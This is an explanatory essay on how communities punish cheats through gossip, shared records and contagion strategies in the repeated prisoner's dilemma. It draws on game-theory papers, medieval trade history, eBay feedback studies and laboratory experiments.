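# Community enforcement through shared records, from medieval traders to online platforms and AI agents

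## Why would strangers punish someone who cheated another?

In community enforcement, people other than the victim punish a cheat. If a merchant sends bad goods to one buyer, other buyers, who lost nothing, may also refuse to trade with him. Economists also call this multilateral punishment. In bilateral punishment, the victim acts alone, usually by refusing to deal with the cheat again.

People who never saw the offence can punish it only if they hear of it. In the usual account of medieval trade, merchants wrote letters naming agents who had cheated them, and courts kept registers. Lenders today look up a borrower's credit file, and buyers on eBay look at a seller's ratings. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) lists merchant coalitions, credit ratings and online ratings as examples of one practice. A record is any information about a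 party's past conduct that later partners can consult, so letters, registers, credit files and ratings are all records. The record keeper is the person, firm, platform or protocol that collects the record and shows it to others.

### What a cheat gains and what a cheat loses

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (keep the deal) or to defect (cheat). The version that Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, use has these payoffs for the player choosing the row:

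| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator, and l is the loss a cooperator suffers when the partner cheats. Both are positive. A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, since 1 + g is more than 1 and 0 is more than −l. Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 0, although each could have had 1 if both had cooperated.

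Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, apply the game to the Champagne fairs, trading fairs in twelfth- and thirteenth-century France. Merchants brought samples there, and when demand exceeded their stock, they sold promises to deliver more goods of the same quality later. After leaving the fair, a seller could send worse goods. They concede that the game is too simple to describe even a plain contract, but it isolates the temptation to cheat.

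When players deal repeatedly, one who cheats today may lose cooperation tomorrow. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period relative to this one. Impatience, a long gap between deals, or a good chance of soon leaving the market lowers δ. With δ = 0.95, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.95 now if it comes next period and about 0.90 if it comes the period after. A payoff of 1 in every future period is worth δ/(1 − δ) = 19 now.

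Suppose two partners meet every period, g = 0.5, and the victim of any cheating never cooperates again. The cheat gains 0.5 once and loses future cooperation worth 19. Honesty is therefore the better policy, as it would be for any discount factor above one third. Milgrom and colleagues compare such a relationship to a bond, a valuable asset that a trader forfeits by cheating.

Now suppose the same trader still does business every period but has many partners, meeting each only once in 100 periods on average. Nothing else changes. Losing one partner now means losing a hundredth of 19, or 0.19. Cheating brings in 0.5, so the trader comes out 0.31 ahead and can then cheat the next partner too. For bilateral punishment to deter cheating at this discount factor, partners would have to meet at least once every 38 periods. If they met only once in 100, δ would have to exceed 0.98.

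A trader who loses all partners, on the other hand, loses 19. The trader is no more patient than before and each relationship is just as thin. The only change is that people who were not party to the deal respond to it. Not all of them need to respond. If each offence led another tenth of the community to hear of it and refuse to cooperate, the trader would lose 1.9 each time, almost four times the gain from cheating.

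A victim cannot make up for the missing help by punishing harder, because, as Ghosh and Ray (2023) point out in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, a partner who is free to leave will never accept a punishment worse than starting again with somebody new. If new partners cannot learn a person's history, they cannot tell a cheat from an honest newcomer. A custom of starting every relationship small, with a "testing loan" or a trial order, can still deter cheating, because anyone who cheats has to start small again. But the custom also means that everybody forgoes some trade. Ghosh and Ray suggest that information about past conduct tends to get worse and then better as countries grow richer. Villagers know who defaulted, migration and new trades create anonymity, and digital credit histories then restore the information. In the Chambar district of Pakistan, at the anonymous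 stage, checking a borrower's background was very expensive, and interest rates within the district ranged from 80 to 200 percent.

### How later partners learn of the offence

Community enforcement works only if a cheat's later partners learn of the offence and find it worthwhile to punish, even though the cheat did them no harm.

Learning that someone has cheated is hard even in ordinary life. People forget, they know little about new partners, and sometimes they do not know whom they are dealing with, as Pei (2023) observes of authors and anonymous journal referees in *Lecture 16*. The victim usually does know, but has little reason to speak. Hajikhameneh and Rubin (2017), in *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement*, note that an eleventh-century merchant who wrote long letters about a dishonest agent spent time and money on a warning that mostly helped others, since he was unlikely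 to use that agent again. The same problem arises online. *How Effective are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* compared a market of strangers, a market of strangers with feedback, and a market in which the same people kept meeting. Feedback made trade substantially more efficient, but it suffered from a public-good problem because ratings mostly benefit people other than those who write them. Fixed partners did not face this problem.

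Noise, meaning mistakes in acting or recording, can also make honest parties look like cheats, or cheats look honest. In the eleventh century, the voyage from Egypt to Sicily took 13 to 50 days. Goods spoiled on the way and ship captains stole from the cargo, so an agent who reported a poor return might be honest and unlucky. Hajikhameneh and Rubin tested how people handle such doubts in a laboratory game where investors never met the same agent twice. An investor who got nothing back could give the agent a permanent bad mark, in some sessions for a fee, but could not tell whether the agent had kept the money or chance had destroyed it. When chance destroyed the money 5 percent of the time, total gains were no lower than with no bad luck, because investors became more willing to deal with agents who had a bad mark, presumably reasoning that it might be undeserved. At 30 percent, investors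 grew wary of agents with good and bad marks alike, and total gains fell.

So a little noise need not ruin a record, though the theory is less reassuring when the temptation is large. In the model of Fudenberg and Wolitzky, each player sees a partner's past successes and failures but not who caused them. A deal with a defector fails, and the failure also goes on the honest partner's history, so punishment spreads to people who did nothing wrong. Noise hurts fixed partnerships too, but punishment does not spread beyond the pair, and their gains fall more slowly as noise or g rises. With g = 0.5, the value in the trader's example, community cooperation in this model becomes impossible once more than one in nine deals between honest partners fails. (This result excludes equilibria in which two partners both defect even though cooperating would also be an equilibrium and would leave both better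 off.) The gap between 0.5 and 19 is therefore a best case, because it assumes that someone is at fault for every failed deal and that everyone knows who it was.

Word can spread through gossip or a kept record. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* defines gossip as a sender telling a receiver about a target who is absent or unaware of what is said. Gossip takes little effort and needs no record keeper, but people lie. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* lists among the field's unsolved questions how reputation can support cooperation when dishonest gossip circulates.

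Disagreement about people's reputations harms cooperation even when everyone is truthful. Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben because she has heard that he cheats. Carl, who has heard nothing against Ben, sees only that Anna turned away a decent man, and he thinks worse of her. When Carl then refuses to help Anna, her friends think worse of him. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) describes how cooperation tends to collapse this way when people judge one another privately, even if they all apply the same moral rule. The paper then adds to its model a small group of observers who announce a single verdict on each person. Those who rely on the announcements no longer disagree about reputations, and cooperation recovers. Two observers usually do as well as a larger group.

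Gossip and a public record differ partly in degree. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) analyses an earlier model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which people first judge what they see on their own and then gossip for a while. Without gossip, people keep their private opinions. The longer they gossip, the more their opinions converge, and in the limit the outcome is the same as with one public record. But a false entry in a record that everyone trusts misleads the whole community, not just the people who happen to hear a false rumour. Whoever controls the entries can also sell them. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to damage honest traders' reputations unless they pay.

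### Why someone who lost nothing would punish

In the prisoner's dilemma, it is easy to explain why a merchant would punish someone he knows has cheated another. He punishes by defecting, which earns him more than cooperating. In a real boycott, however, a merchant who turns a cheat away may give up a profitable sale. Milgrom and colleagues offer a reason that covers this case as well. A merchant who fails to punish when the rules require it commits an offence himself, and the next merchant he meets will punish him.

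They prove that a simple rule can sustain this. A trader cooperates unless he followed the rule last period and his present partner did not, in which case he defects. An offender is punished by cooperating while his partner defects, and his record is then clean. With g = 0.5, l = 1 and δ = 0.95, a trader who cheats gains 0.5 now but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next period, a loss worth 1.9 today. An offender who resists the punishment saves 1 but faces the same punishment a period later, a loss again worth 1.9 today. A trader who spares an offender earns 1 instead of 1.5 and is himself punished next period. One period of punishment is therefore enough to ensure that nobody gains by departing from the rule. The same is true whenever δ is at least as large as both g/(1 + l) and l/(1 + l), however traders are matched.

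This gives traders a reason to punish, but it requires them to know a great deal. To judge whether a partner's last defection was an offence or a rightful punishment, a trader must know what the other side had done before, whether that was itself a punishment, and so on. Milgrom and colleagues think keeping a large community this well informed would be far too costly, and they explain medieval commercial judges as a way of getting just enough information to the people who needed it. Theorists have studied how little information is enough ever since Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a simple label can be sufficient, and that in some cases players need no record at all.

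Strangers may also avoid a known cheat to protect themselves, because they expect someone who cheated before to cheat again. They need no rule obliging them to do this, and nobody has to check that they comply. A record can therefore have two separate effects. One is discipline, where people change their behavior because they know later partners will look at the record. The other is screening, which only sorts good partners from bad and would work even if people could not change their behavior. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, draws the same distinction between expecting someone "to do something" and believing someone "to be something". For example, ratings discipline a seller who would cut corners without them, and screen out a seller who is careless by nature and loses customers as a result.

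Discipline and screening are hard to tell apart in practice, since both leave buyers with better service. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback on buyers, so that buyers could complain without getting a bad rating in return. Negative ratings of sellers nevertheless fell by half, and disputes fell by 17 percent. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attributed 49 to 77 percent of the improvement to screening, in which bad sellers shrink or leave, and the rest to discipline, in which sellers do better.

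An earlier study of the same change, by Klein and colleagues, credited all of the improvement to discipline because it found no significant rise in the number of sellers who quit. Hui and colleagues answer that those sellers were unusually experienced, since Klein and colleagues had begun following them more than a year before the change, and that a bad seller can lose business without quitting. Their method still attributes 48 to 58 percent of the improvement to screening when applied to the earlier study's data. These shares are only approximate, but it is hard to see how screening could have contributed nothing.

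All these records are about broken deals, and they hurt a seller who cheats because buyers who read them stay away. A confrontation history, which records who threatened, resisted, yielded or fought in past disputes, may instead help the person recorded. Cabral mentions the monopolist with a reputation for being tough on firms that enter its market. This is a reputation for resolve, meaning that others believe, from past conduct, that the party will stand firm when challenged. Rivals who read that the monopolist has fought every newcomer stay away, so it keeps its market.

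## Can cooperation hold when nobody keeps a record?

Suppose traders have no records of anyone's past, cannot recognise a partner from an earlier deal, and know only what happened in their own deals. Kandori proved that such a community can still cooperate, because people can punish a cheat without knowing who he is.

Traders who keep no records can enforce cooperation by contagion. Everyone starts out cooperating. Once a trader defects, both he and his partner defect against everyone they meet. Their next partners, who did nothing wrong, respond in the same way. Defection spreads until no one cooperates, and the original cheat has no honest partners left.

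### A community of four

In this example, four traders, Maria, Tom, Ines and Omar, pair up at random each period, with g = 0.5, l = 1 and δ = 0.95. In period 0 Maria cheats Tom. In period 1 Maria and Tom both defect, whomever they meet. With probability 1/3 they meet each other, and Ines and Omar notice nothing. With probability 2/3 one meets Ines and the other meets Omar, and from then on all four defect. Cooperation disappears after two and a half periods on average, counting the one in which Maria cheated.

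Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, derive formulas for a cheat's expected payoff as defection spreads. She earns 1 + g from each partner who is still honest and nothing from the others, so her payoff depends on how many honest partners she meets before they run out. For four traders, the expected discounted number of such meetings is (3 + δ)/(3 − δ), here 1.93. Maria's cheating is therefore worth 1.5 × 1.93 = 2.89, while honesty would earn her 1 in every period, worth 20. Contagion deters her at any discount factor above 0.54. If everyone learned of the offence at once, a discount factor of one third would be enough, because Maria could not find another honest trader to cheat before defection had spread to everyone, as she may under contagion.

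Tom's defection is harder to explain. He has to defect against people who never harmed him, knowing that this will help destroy the cooperation he benefits from. If he cooperated for one more period to slow the spread of defection, he would lose 0.5 if he met an honest trader and 1 if he met Maria, or 0.67 on average. He might keep one trader honest a little longer, but this helps him only if he meets that same trader next and cheats him. That chance is worth 0.32, less than he would lose by cooperating, so he defects.

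With other payoffs, Tom would keep cooperating. If g = 0.1 and l = 0.2, he loses 0.13 and gains 0.23 by cooperating once more. Maria can work this out too, so she has much less to fear. Kandori's theorem therefore requires l to be large enough that a trader who suspects there are defectors will not cooperate. In a big community, a trader who has just been cheated will almost certainly meet someone honest next, so l has to be very large to stop him from cooperating. Camera and Gioffré show that l = N − 2 is always enough in a community of N. In a community of 100, a trader would then lose as much from being cheated once as he earns from 98 honest deals. Pei calls the values of l that large communities need implausible, and adds that a single defection, even an accidental one, ends cooperation for good.

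### Softer punishment

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) removed the condition on l by making the punishment milder. Suppose that after each period all traders see the same random number, such as a lottery draw. Whenever it exceeds a cutoff, they ignore the past and cooperate again. The prospect of this amnesty weakens the deterrent against cheating, but it also gives traders less reason to slow the spread of cheating, since the amnesty may stop it anyway.

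Ellison sets the cutoff so that a trader is only just deterred from cheating when everyone else is honest. Once defection has begun, another defector does less damage than the first one did, so anyone who has met a defector strictly prefers to defect. In the example with g = 0.1 and l = 0.2, this means an amnesty after 78 percent of periods. Tom's gain from holding back falls from 0.23 to 0.05, which is less than the 0.13 he loses by doing so. A suitable cutoff exists for any g, l and community size if players are patient enough.

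Traders can do without the lottery by treating the periods as, say, thirty separate games played in turn. Periods 0, 30, 60 and so on then make up one game. Tom, who was cheated in period 0, retaliates only in those periods and behaves in all others as if nothing had happened. Since the next round of the same game is thirty periods away, traders give it a weight of 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, which makes the punishment about as mild as it is with the amnesty.

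Mistakes also do less harm than in Kandori's version. If players occasionally defect by accident, independently of one another, amnesties keep restoring cooperation, and players cooperate nearly all the time as long as accidents are rare enough. Without the lottery, cooperation eventually breaks down, but patient players lose little if accidents are rare. Pei points out that amnesties may not restore cooperation if a player always defects. People who have met many defectors may conclude that the community is full of them and see no point in cooperating again.

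### When punishing costs the punisher

All of this relies on the fact that, in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who punishes by defecting gains immediately. A buyer who has received shoddy goods can instead lose by punishing. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) gives an example in which a seller chooses high or low effort while a buyer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The buyer gets 2 from an expensive product made with high effort and 1 from a cheap one, but an expensive product made with low effort gives her −1. Suppose there are ten buyers and ten sellers, and one seller cheats in the first period. His victim will probably meet one of the nine honest sellers next. Buying the expensive product again brings her 1.7 on average, while switching to the cheap one brings only 0.9. Switching would also turn another seller into a cheat, which would hurt her later. She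 therefore keeps buying the expensive product, and with more than two buyers and two sellers, plain contagion fails however patient everyone is.

Deb and González-Díaz fix it by delaying the punishment. The game opens with a long trust-building phase in which sellers work hard and buyers who are cheated do not react. In a shorter second phase, sellers put in low effort while buyers keep buying the expensive product. After that, everyone is honest for good. If a seller cheats a buyer during the first phase, she assumes that he has been cheating since the first period and has by now cheated nearly all the other buyers. She expects them all to start punishing when the second phase begins, so she loses little by joining in. A 2014 version of the paper estimates that communities of around twenty people are large enough for this to work in most games.

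Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved a general folk theorem for anonymous players who meet at random. Under such a theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than they could guarantee on their own. But the strategies used to prove these theorems can be elaborate, and everyone has to know which one the others are following.

### What people did in the laboratory

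Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether people come to cooperate under these conditions. They put 160 students into groups of four, whose members met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma with g and l both equal to one third. After each period the game continued with probability 0.95, which serves as the discount factor. Contagion can sustain full cooperation in this game when that probability is above 0.443. Each student played five such games, never with the same person in more than one.

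| What subjects could see or do | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Only their own partner's action, without knowing who it was | 59.5% |
| Everyone's actions, without names | 58.6% |
| Only their own partner's action, but could pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner | 74.2% |
| Everyone's past actions, with identity numbers | 81.5% |

Strangers with no record cooperated more than half the time, and the rate rose with practice, from 55.2 percent in the first two games to 66.5 percent in the last two. In groups of fourteen the rate was 23.6 percent, but those subjects played only one game, so they could not learn from earlier ones.

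Subjects partly followed the contagion strategy. After meeting a defector, the average subject without a record became 43 to 55 percentage points less likely to cooperate, and cooperation did not recover over the following periods. Yet about 40 percent of actions did not fit the strategy. When cooperators could fine defectors, they did so in 58 percent of encounters. Purely self-interested players would never do this, because the fine costs the victim money and warns nobody else. Subjects who had imposed a fine cooperated 75.5 percent of the time in the next period, compared with 46.7 percent for those who had not fined the defector. Fines seem to have worked mainly by letting victims retaliate against the defector instead of the next stranger. But because fines used up money, groups achieved only 65 percent of the possible gains.

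Seeing everyone's actions without names did not raise cooperation, although it would have let the whole group react at once. Subjects disliked punishing indiscriminately. When they could see names, they mostly defected against people who had cheated them personally and tended to ignore what those people had done to others. Part of the high cooperation in that treatment probably came from bilateral punishment, which is easy in a group of four, where any two people meet every third period on average.

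### Large communities and committed defectors

In theory, contagion should have its greatest advantage over bilateral punishment in large groups. Any two members of a community of 10,000 meet about a hundredth as often as any two members of a community of 100, but defection takes only about twice as long to spread through the larger community, because each new defector leads others to defect.

That speed is a weakness if some people always defect. Ellison noted that one "crazy" player would be enough to defeat contagion, and called it "fairly implausible" that a large population contains none. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no other strategy does better in large anonymous groups. Suppose that some players always defect and nobody knows how many. A rational player who copies them from the start has the same effect on the group as one more committed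 defector. In a large group, one more hardly changes how others behave. Committed defectors therefore cannot earn much more than rational players do, or rational players would copy them. But in any given period a defector in such a group earns distinctly more than a cooperator, so rational players must hardly ever cooperate.

With g = 0.5 and l = 1, in a very large population that contains 1,000 committed defectors on average, the formula limits rational players to cooperating at most 8 percent of the time. With 100 defectors the limit is 24 percent, and with one the formula sets no limit. These limits hold however patient the players are, and even if they see everything that others do, as long as they cannot treat a known cheat differently from anyone else.

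Sugaya and Wolitzky's working paper *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020) notes that a community can avoid this breakdown by splitting into smaller groups, though it gives up some trade. Players who can recognise one another can punish bilaterally, but cooperation still fails when the group is large relative to their patience. Their *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023) extends the negative result to settings where players can reward or punish particular people, provided a committed defector always ends up better off than the average member. Voluntary contribution to a public good is one such setting.

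### Noise and small stakes

Honest failures do similar damage, and in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model they set off contagion even though partners can see each other's histories. The community does best by tolerating most failures. A player whose deal fails keeps cooperating with some fixed probability and otherwise defects permanently. If one in ten honest deals fails, g = 0.5 and players stay in the market for 20 periods on average, only about 4 percent of failures need to lead to permanent defection. Even so, one player in six is a defector at any given time.

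Let p be the probability that a deal between two cooperators succeeds. For sufficiently patient players, a fixed partnership achieves at best 1 − g(1 − p)/p of the gains from full cooperation. A community achieves μ², where μ = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p] is the share of players who still cooperate, and nothing at all when the number under the root is negative. Some values show how differently the two respond to temptation:

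| g | Community, 5% of deals fail | Partnership, 5% fail | Community, 10% fail | Partnership, 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 97% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 96% | 0% | 92% |

The partnership always does at least slightly better, so a community is worth having only if dealing with many people brings some other benefit, such as specialisation. Suppose that benefit makes every deal 5 percent more valuable, and one deal in ten fails. The community then does better than the partnership at g = 0.1 and much worse at g = 0.5. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are better suited to low-stakes relationships, such as exchanging advice or recommending people for jobs, and that people should keep high-stakes dealings for fixed partners. Their conclusion assumes that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains from cooperating as stakes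 rise. Economists commonly assume this, but Fudenberg and Wolitzky know of no direct evidence for it.

A community could match a partnership for small enough g if two partners sometimes both defected even when they could agree to do better. A more practical remedy is to let players refuse a deal. If an honest player can refuse a defector without the refusal counting as a failure, punishment no longer spreads to the innocent. With g = 0.5 and one deal in ten failing, the community's gains rise from 69 to 89 percent of the maximum, but only if whoever keeps the record can tell a refusal from a failed deal.

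## How much must a record say?

A record has to contain more than a list of successes and failures to distinguish a refusal from a failed deal. But the players may need to see very little. In the second main result of his 1992 paper, Kandori gives each player a label that partners can read, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. A fixed rule updates the label after every meeting. With suitable labels, a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members.

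### A label in place of a history

Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, explains that Kandori's label is the number of periods for which others should punish the player. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a rule might work like this. Rosa cheats a partner, and her label rises from 0 to 2. In the next period she meets Paul, whose label is 0. He reads her label and defects, while she has to cooperate. Her label then falls to 1. After she does the same with one more partner, it returns to 0 and people cooperate with her again. Meanwhile, players with a label of 0 go on cooperating with each other.

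The rule that Milgrom and colleagues proposed for traders amounts to a label that lasts one period. With g = 0.5, l = 1 and δ = 0.95, a second period of punishment raises the amount a cheater loses from 1.9 to 3.7. If Rosa resists by defecting against Paul, her label goes back to 2, and if Paul spares her, he gets a label of 2 himself. Kandori's theorem requires a game in which punishers can profit, as Paul does by earning 1.5 instead of 1. Otherwise, people who expected to meet many offenders might prefer not to punish them.

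*Social Norms and Random Matching Games* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1995) uses a "status" in much the same way as a label. A player's next status depends only on the two partners' present statuses and on what they do to each other. But as Clark and colleagues point out, the paper's proof makes a bad status permanent, so it fails if there are mistakes. If a record keeper misread one honest act in a hundred, half of honest players would have a permanent bad status after 69 periods. Kandori's labels expire, so players can recover from mistakes.

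Players need to read only one number, but a record keeper has to update it. To do this correctly, the record keeper must know what both partners did and which labels they had. Kandori assumed that such a record keeper exists, and wrote that how to provide the information was perhaps the most important question his paper left open.

### Judging the person who punishes

Much of the research on labels uses a simpler game, in which one person decides whether to help another at a cost. Labels are either good or bad, and people help good partners and refuse bad ones. Researchers have compared several rules for labelling the person who made the choice:

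| Rule | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner | Good labels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | 50% |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | 95% |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | 50% |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | 95% |

The last column assumes that everyone relies on one public record and that its keeper enters the wrong label one time in twenty. Under image scoring and shunning, anyone who rightly refuses a bad partner is labeled bad too. Bad labels therefore spread until half the population has one, and rarer mistakes only slow the spread.

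Image scoring also gives people no reason to refuse a bad partner. A helper gives up the same amount and earns the same good label whoever the partner is, so anyone willing to help a good partner should also help a bad one. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, conclude that people would treat the two differently only if they were indifferent between helping and refusing.

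Simple standing and stern judging solve both problems, because people can refuse a bad partner without losing their good label. But, like the traders' rule, they require knowing a chain of past events. Whether Anna was right to refuse Ben depends on whether Ben was bad, which depends in turn on his partners' histories. Unless a trusted record keeper updates the labels as events happen, players have to trace this chain themselves, and Jindani notes that the amount of information they need grows without limit over time.

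Group projects complicate the judgement further because a group can contain both good and bad members. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined groups of three who contribute to a common pool. Of the 4,096 possible labelling rules, 128 sustained high cooperation even when contributing brought the group little benefit. All 128 count contributing as good when both other members are good, and allow a good player to withhold a contribution when exactly one of the other members is bad. Under 12 of these rules, cooperation collapses if too many people start out bad, because bad players have hardly any way to earn a good label.

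Jindani avoids the long chain of histories by letting each player deal with at least three partners per period. If Anna refused Ben, she broke the rule if his other partners dealt with him, but was right if they all refused him too. Later partners therefore only have to compare her action with what most others did, and in Jindani's prisoner's dilemma example they look back just one period. The method fails if the only mistakes are errors of observation, because someone who sees Anna do something unusual will then assume he has misread her record and will not expect anyone else to punish her.

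Players who have only one partner at a time can rely on what Clark and colleagues call second-order records, which show what a player and their partner each did in a meeting. Suppose that bad players always defect. If Anna's record shows that she and Ben both defected, she was probably punishing him, but if she defected while he cooperated, she cheated. Others can therefore judge Anna without looking up Ben's history. If players stay long enough and mistakes are rare enough, such records can sustain nearly full cooperation for any g and l. However, a victim's record looks the same as that of someone who spared an offender, since both cooperated with a defector, so in this construction both lose their good standing.

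Online platforms differ in how much of this context they provide. Buyers on eBay rate a seller without knowing how the seller's earlier partners behaved. Airbnb users can also look up the feedback a prospective partner left for others.

### Counting defections

A first-order record shows only what a player did, not the standing of the player's partners. Clark and colleagues study about the simplest such record, a count of the player's defections.

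In their model, a very large population meets in random pairs. Each player stays for another period with probability γ, so the average stay is 1/(1 − γ) periods, and newcomers with a count of 0 replace those who leave. Every defection adds 1 to a player's count. Cooperation normally leaves the count unchanged, but with probability ε the record keeper adds 1 by mistake. The community chooses a tolerance K, and two partners cooperate if both their counts are below K. Otherwise both defect. Because counts never fall, a player whose count reaches K never cooperates again, and nobody cooperates with her.

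The tolerance must be high enough to absorb mistakes. Suppose players stay for five periods on average and ε is 2 percent. With K = 1, only 25 percent of players have a good record. Each mistake creates a defector, and honest players who meet that defector have to defect too, which ruins their records. With K = 2, the share with a good record can settle at 65 or 99 percent, depending on players' starting counts.

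Players must also find the rule worth following. Let μ be the share of players with good records, and suppose that players stay for a long time and mistakes are rare. A player whose count is K − 1 will ruin her record if she defects once more. She earns 1 from every cooperator she meets until she meets a defector, which comes to μ/(1 − μ) on average. When she meets a defector, she could cooperate, lose l, and keep a record worth another μ/(1 − μ). She will defect, as the rule requires, only if l is larger than μ/(1 − μ), which means μ must be below l/(1 + l).

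A newcomer risks less by defecting. One extra mark means that she will lose her good record one defector sooner. The loss is again μ/(1 − μ), but only if she stays long enough to use up her tolerance, which happens with probability 1 − μ. She therefore loses μ on average from the mark, and will be honest only if μ is larger than g.

The community therefore needs a tolerance that keeps μ between g and l/(1 + l), which is possible only if

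g < l/(1 + l).

Clark and colleagues prove that when this holds, the highest share of cooperators the rule can sustain approaches l/(1 + l) as lifetimes get longer and mistakes rarer. When g is larger than l/(1 + l), the share falls to zero. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the share approaches about 0.71. Since both partners need good records, they cooperate in only about half of all meetings. With l = 1, as in the example of Rosa and Paul, the upper and lower limits for μ are both 0.5, so the rule can't sustain cooperation.

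There can be too many cooperators, because the more there are, the more a good record is worth and the more a player will put up with to keep it. In the example with K = 2, g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, players would follow the rule if 65 percent had good records, but not if 99 percent did, because someone with a count of 1 would then rather be cheated than punish a defector.

The ceiling of 0.71 applies to this rule, and other rules can do better with first-order records. In their later paper, Clark and colleagues show that nearly full cooperation is possible if g is smaller than l and either g < 1 or l > g + g². (They consider only equilibria in which players strictly prefer to follow the rule, and in which two partners never settle for an outcome when they could agree on another that is better for both.) For g below 1, players divide time into many separate games, as in Ellison's version of contagion,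 and keep a separate record for each. A player takes part in each game only a few times before leaving, so rare mistakes ruin few records. Nearly full cooperation is then possible again at g = 0.5 and l = 1, although the record now has to show when each defection happened.

When g is 1 or more, cooperation also depends on some players cooperating even with known defectors. These players are the closest to losing their good records and have the most to lose from another mark. The simple tolerance rule fails if they are this lenient, but this rule requires it. Because they defect less, fewer of them become permanent defectors, and other players meet fewer people they have to punish.

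### When cheating pays most against a cooperator

All these rules for first-order records require g to be smaller than l. Economists call the actions in such games strategic complements, because a player gives up less by cooperating when the partner cooperates too. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals that mob a predator, which is much less risky when others join in. If g is larger than l, the actions are strategic substitutes, and a player gains most by cheating a cooperator. Two firms that agree to restrict output can be in this position. A firm gains more by breaking the agreement if the other keeps to it, because the price stays high. In the game where a player gives something up to help a partner, g and l are equal, since the player gives up the same amount whatever the partner does.

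A first-order record gives a player the same mark for defecting, whoever her partner was. Suppose a mark reduces her future gains from cooperation by 0.8. Let g be what she gains by cheating an honest partner, and l what she saves by defecting against a known cheat. If g is 0.5 and l is 1, she cooperates with honest partners and punishes cheats. If g is 1 and l is 0.5, she cheats honest partners and cooperates with cheats. A larger penalty does not help, because any penalty large enough to protect honest partners also stops her from punishing cheats.

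Clark and colleagues prove that when g is at least as large as l, any player who strictly prefers to follow the rule must either cooperate with everyone or defect against everyone. A good record then doesn't change how others treat its owner, so nobody has a reason to earn one, and everyone defects.

The difficulty disappears if players can refuse to deal. Players may be tempted to cheat an honest partner, but they have no reason to turn one away, so the record keeper can mark only defections and need not judge whether a refusal was deserved. First-order records can then support cooperation even when g is larger than l. A boycott therefore needs a much simpler record than a rule under which merchants cheat those who cheated others. Clark and colleagues relate this to a debate about whether human cooperation depends on people who actively punish cheats or whether it is enough to avoid them.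 Their result favours avoidance, at least where people know little about the context of each other's actions.

### A few past actions

People often hear only a few stories about a new partner. In the model in *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018), each player sees a small random sample of what the partner did to others. A few players ignore their own interests and follow a fixed habit, such as choosing at random. Their presence undermines contagion and other explanations of cooperation.

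If g is larger than l, everyone else always defects, however many actions they see. If g is smaller than l and players see at least two actions, they can cooperate, and under Heller and Mohlin's assumptions there is essentially only one way to do it. Players cooperate if they see no defections, defect if they see two or more, and defect with some probability if they see exactly one. With samples of two, g = 0.5, l = 1 and a few people who choose at random, that probability is about 15 percent, so players should usually forgive one bad report. Cheating still leaves a player worse off on average. Each defection appears in an average of two later samples, and each time the cheater has about a 15 percent chance of losing 1 + l = 2. The expected loss is 0.59, which is more than the 0.5 gained by cheating a partner with a clean sample.

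Heller and Mohlin then vary what a sample of at least two past deals shows:

| What players see | Condition for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| The partner's actions | g < l |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | g < (1 + l)/2 |
| Both sides' actions | g < (1 + l)/2 |
| The partner's actions, but only where the other side cooperated | none |

Seeing both sides' actions, rather than only the partner's, can help or hurt cooperation. With g = 0.5 and l = 0.2, players can cooperate if they see both sides' actions but not if they see only the partner's. With g = 1.5 and l = 1.8, the reverse is true.

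The limit of (1 + l)/2 arises because a cheat gains g and loses 1 + l each time someone cheats him in return. If g is more than half of 1 + l, cheating is unprofitable only if each defection leads, on average, to more than half a defection against the cheat. When the record shows only that a deal went wrong, the victim looks as bad as the cheat and suffers as many defections. Each defection then causes more than one new defection in total, and cooperation collapses.

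When players see both sides' actions, the problem is how they predict a partner's behavior. Above the limit, ordinary players react so strongly to bad reports that someone who cheated a cooperator was probably an ordinary player responding to a bad report. Defecting against another defector is a worse sign, so players become most suspicious of people who did that, and people who cheat cooperators are punished too lightly. If the record leaves out everything people did to defectors, this cannot happen, and cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma.

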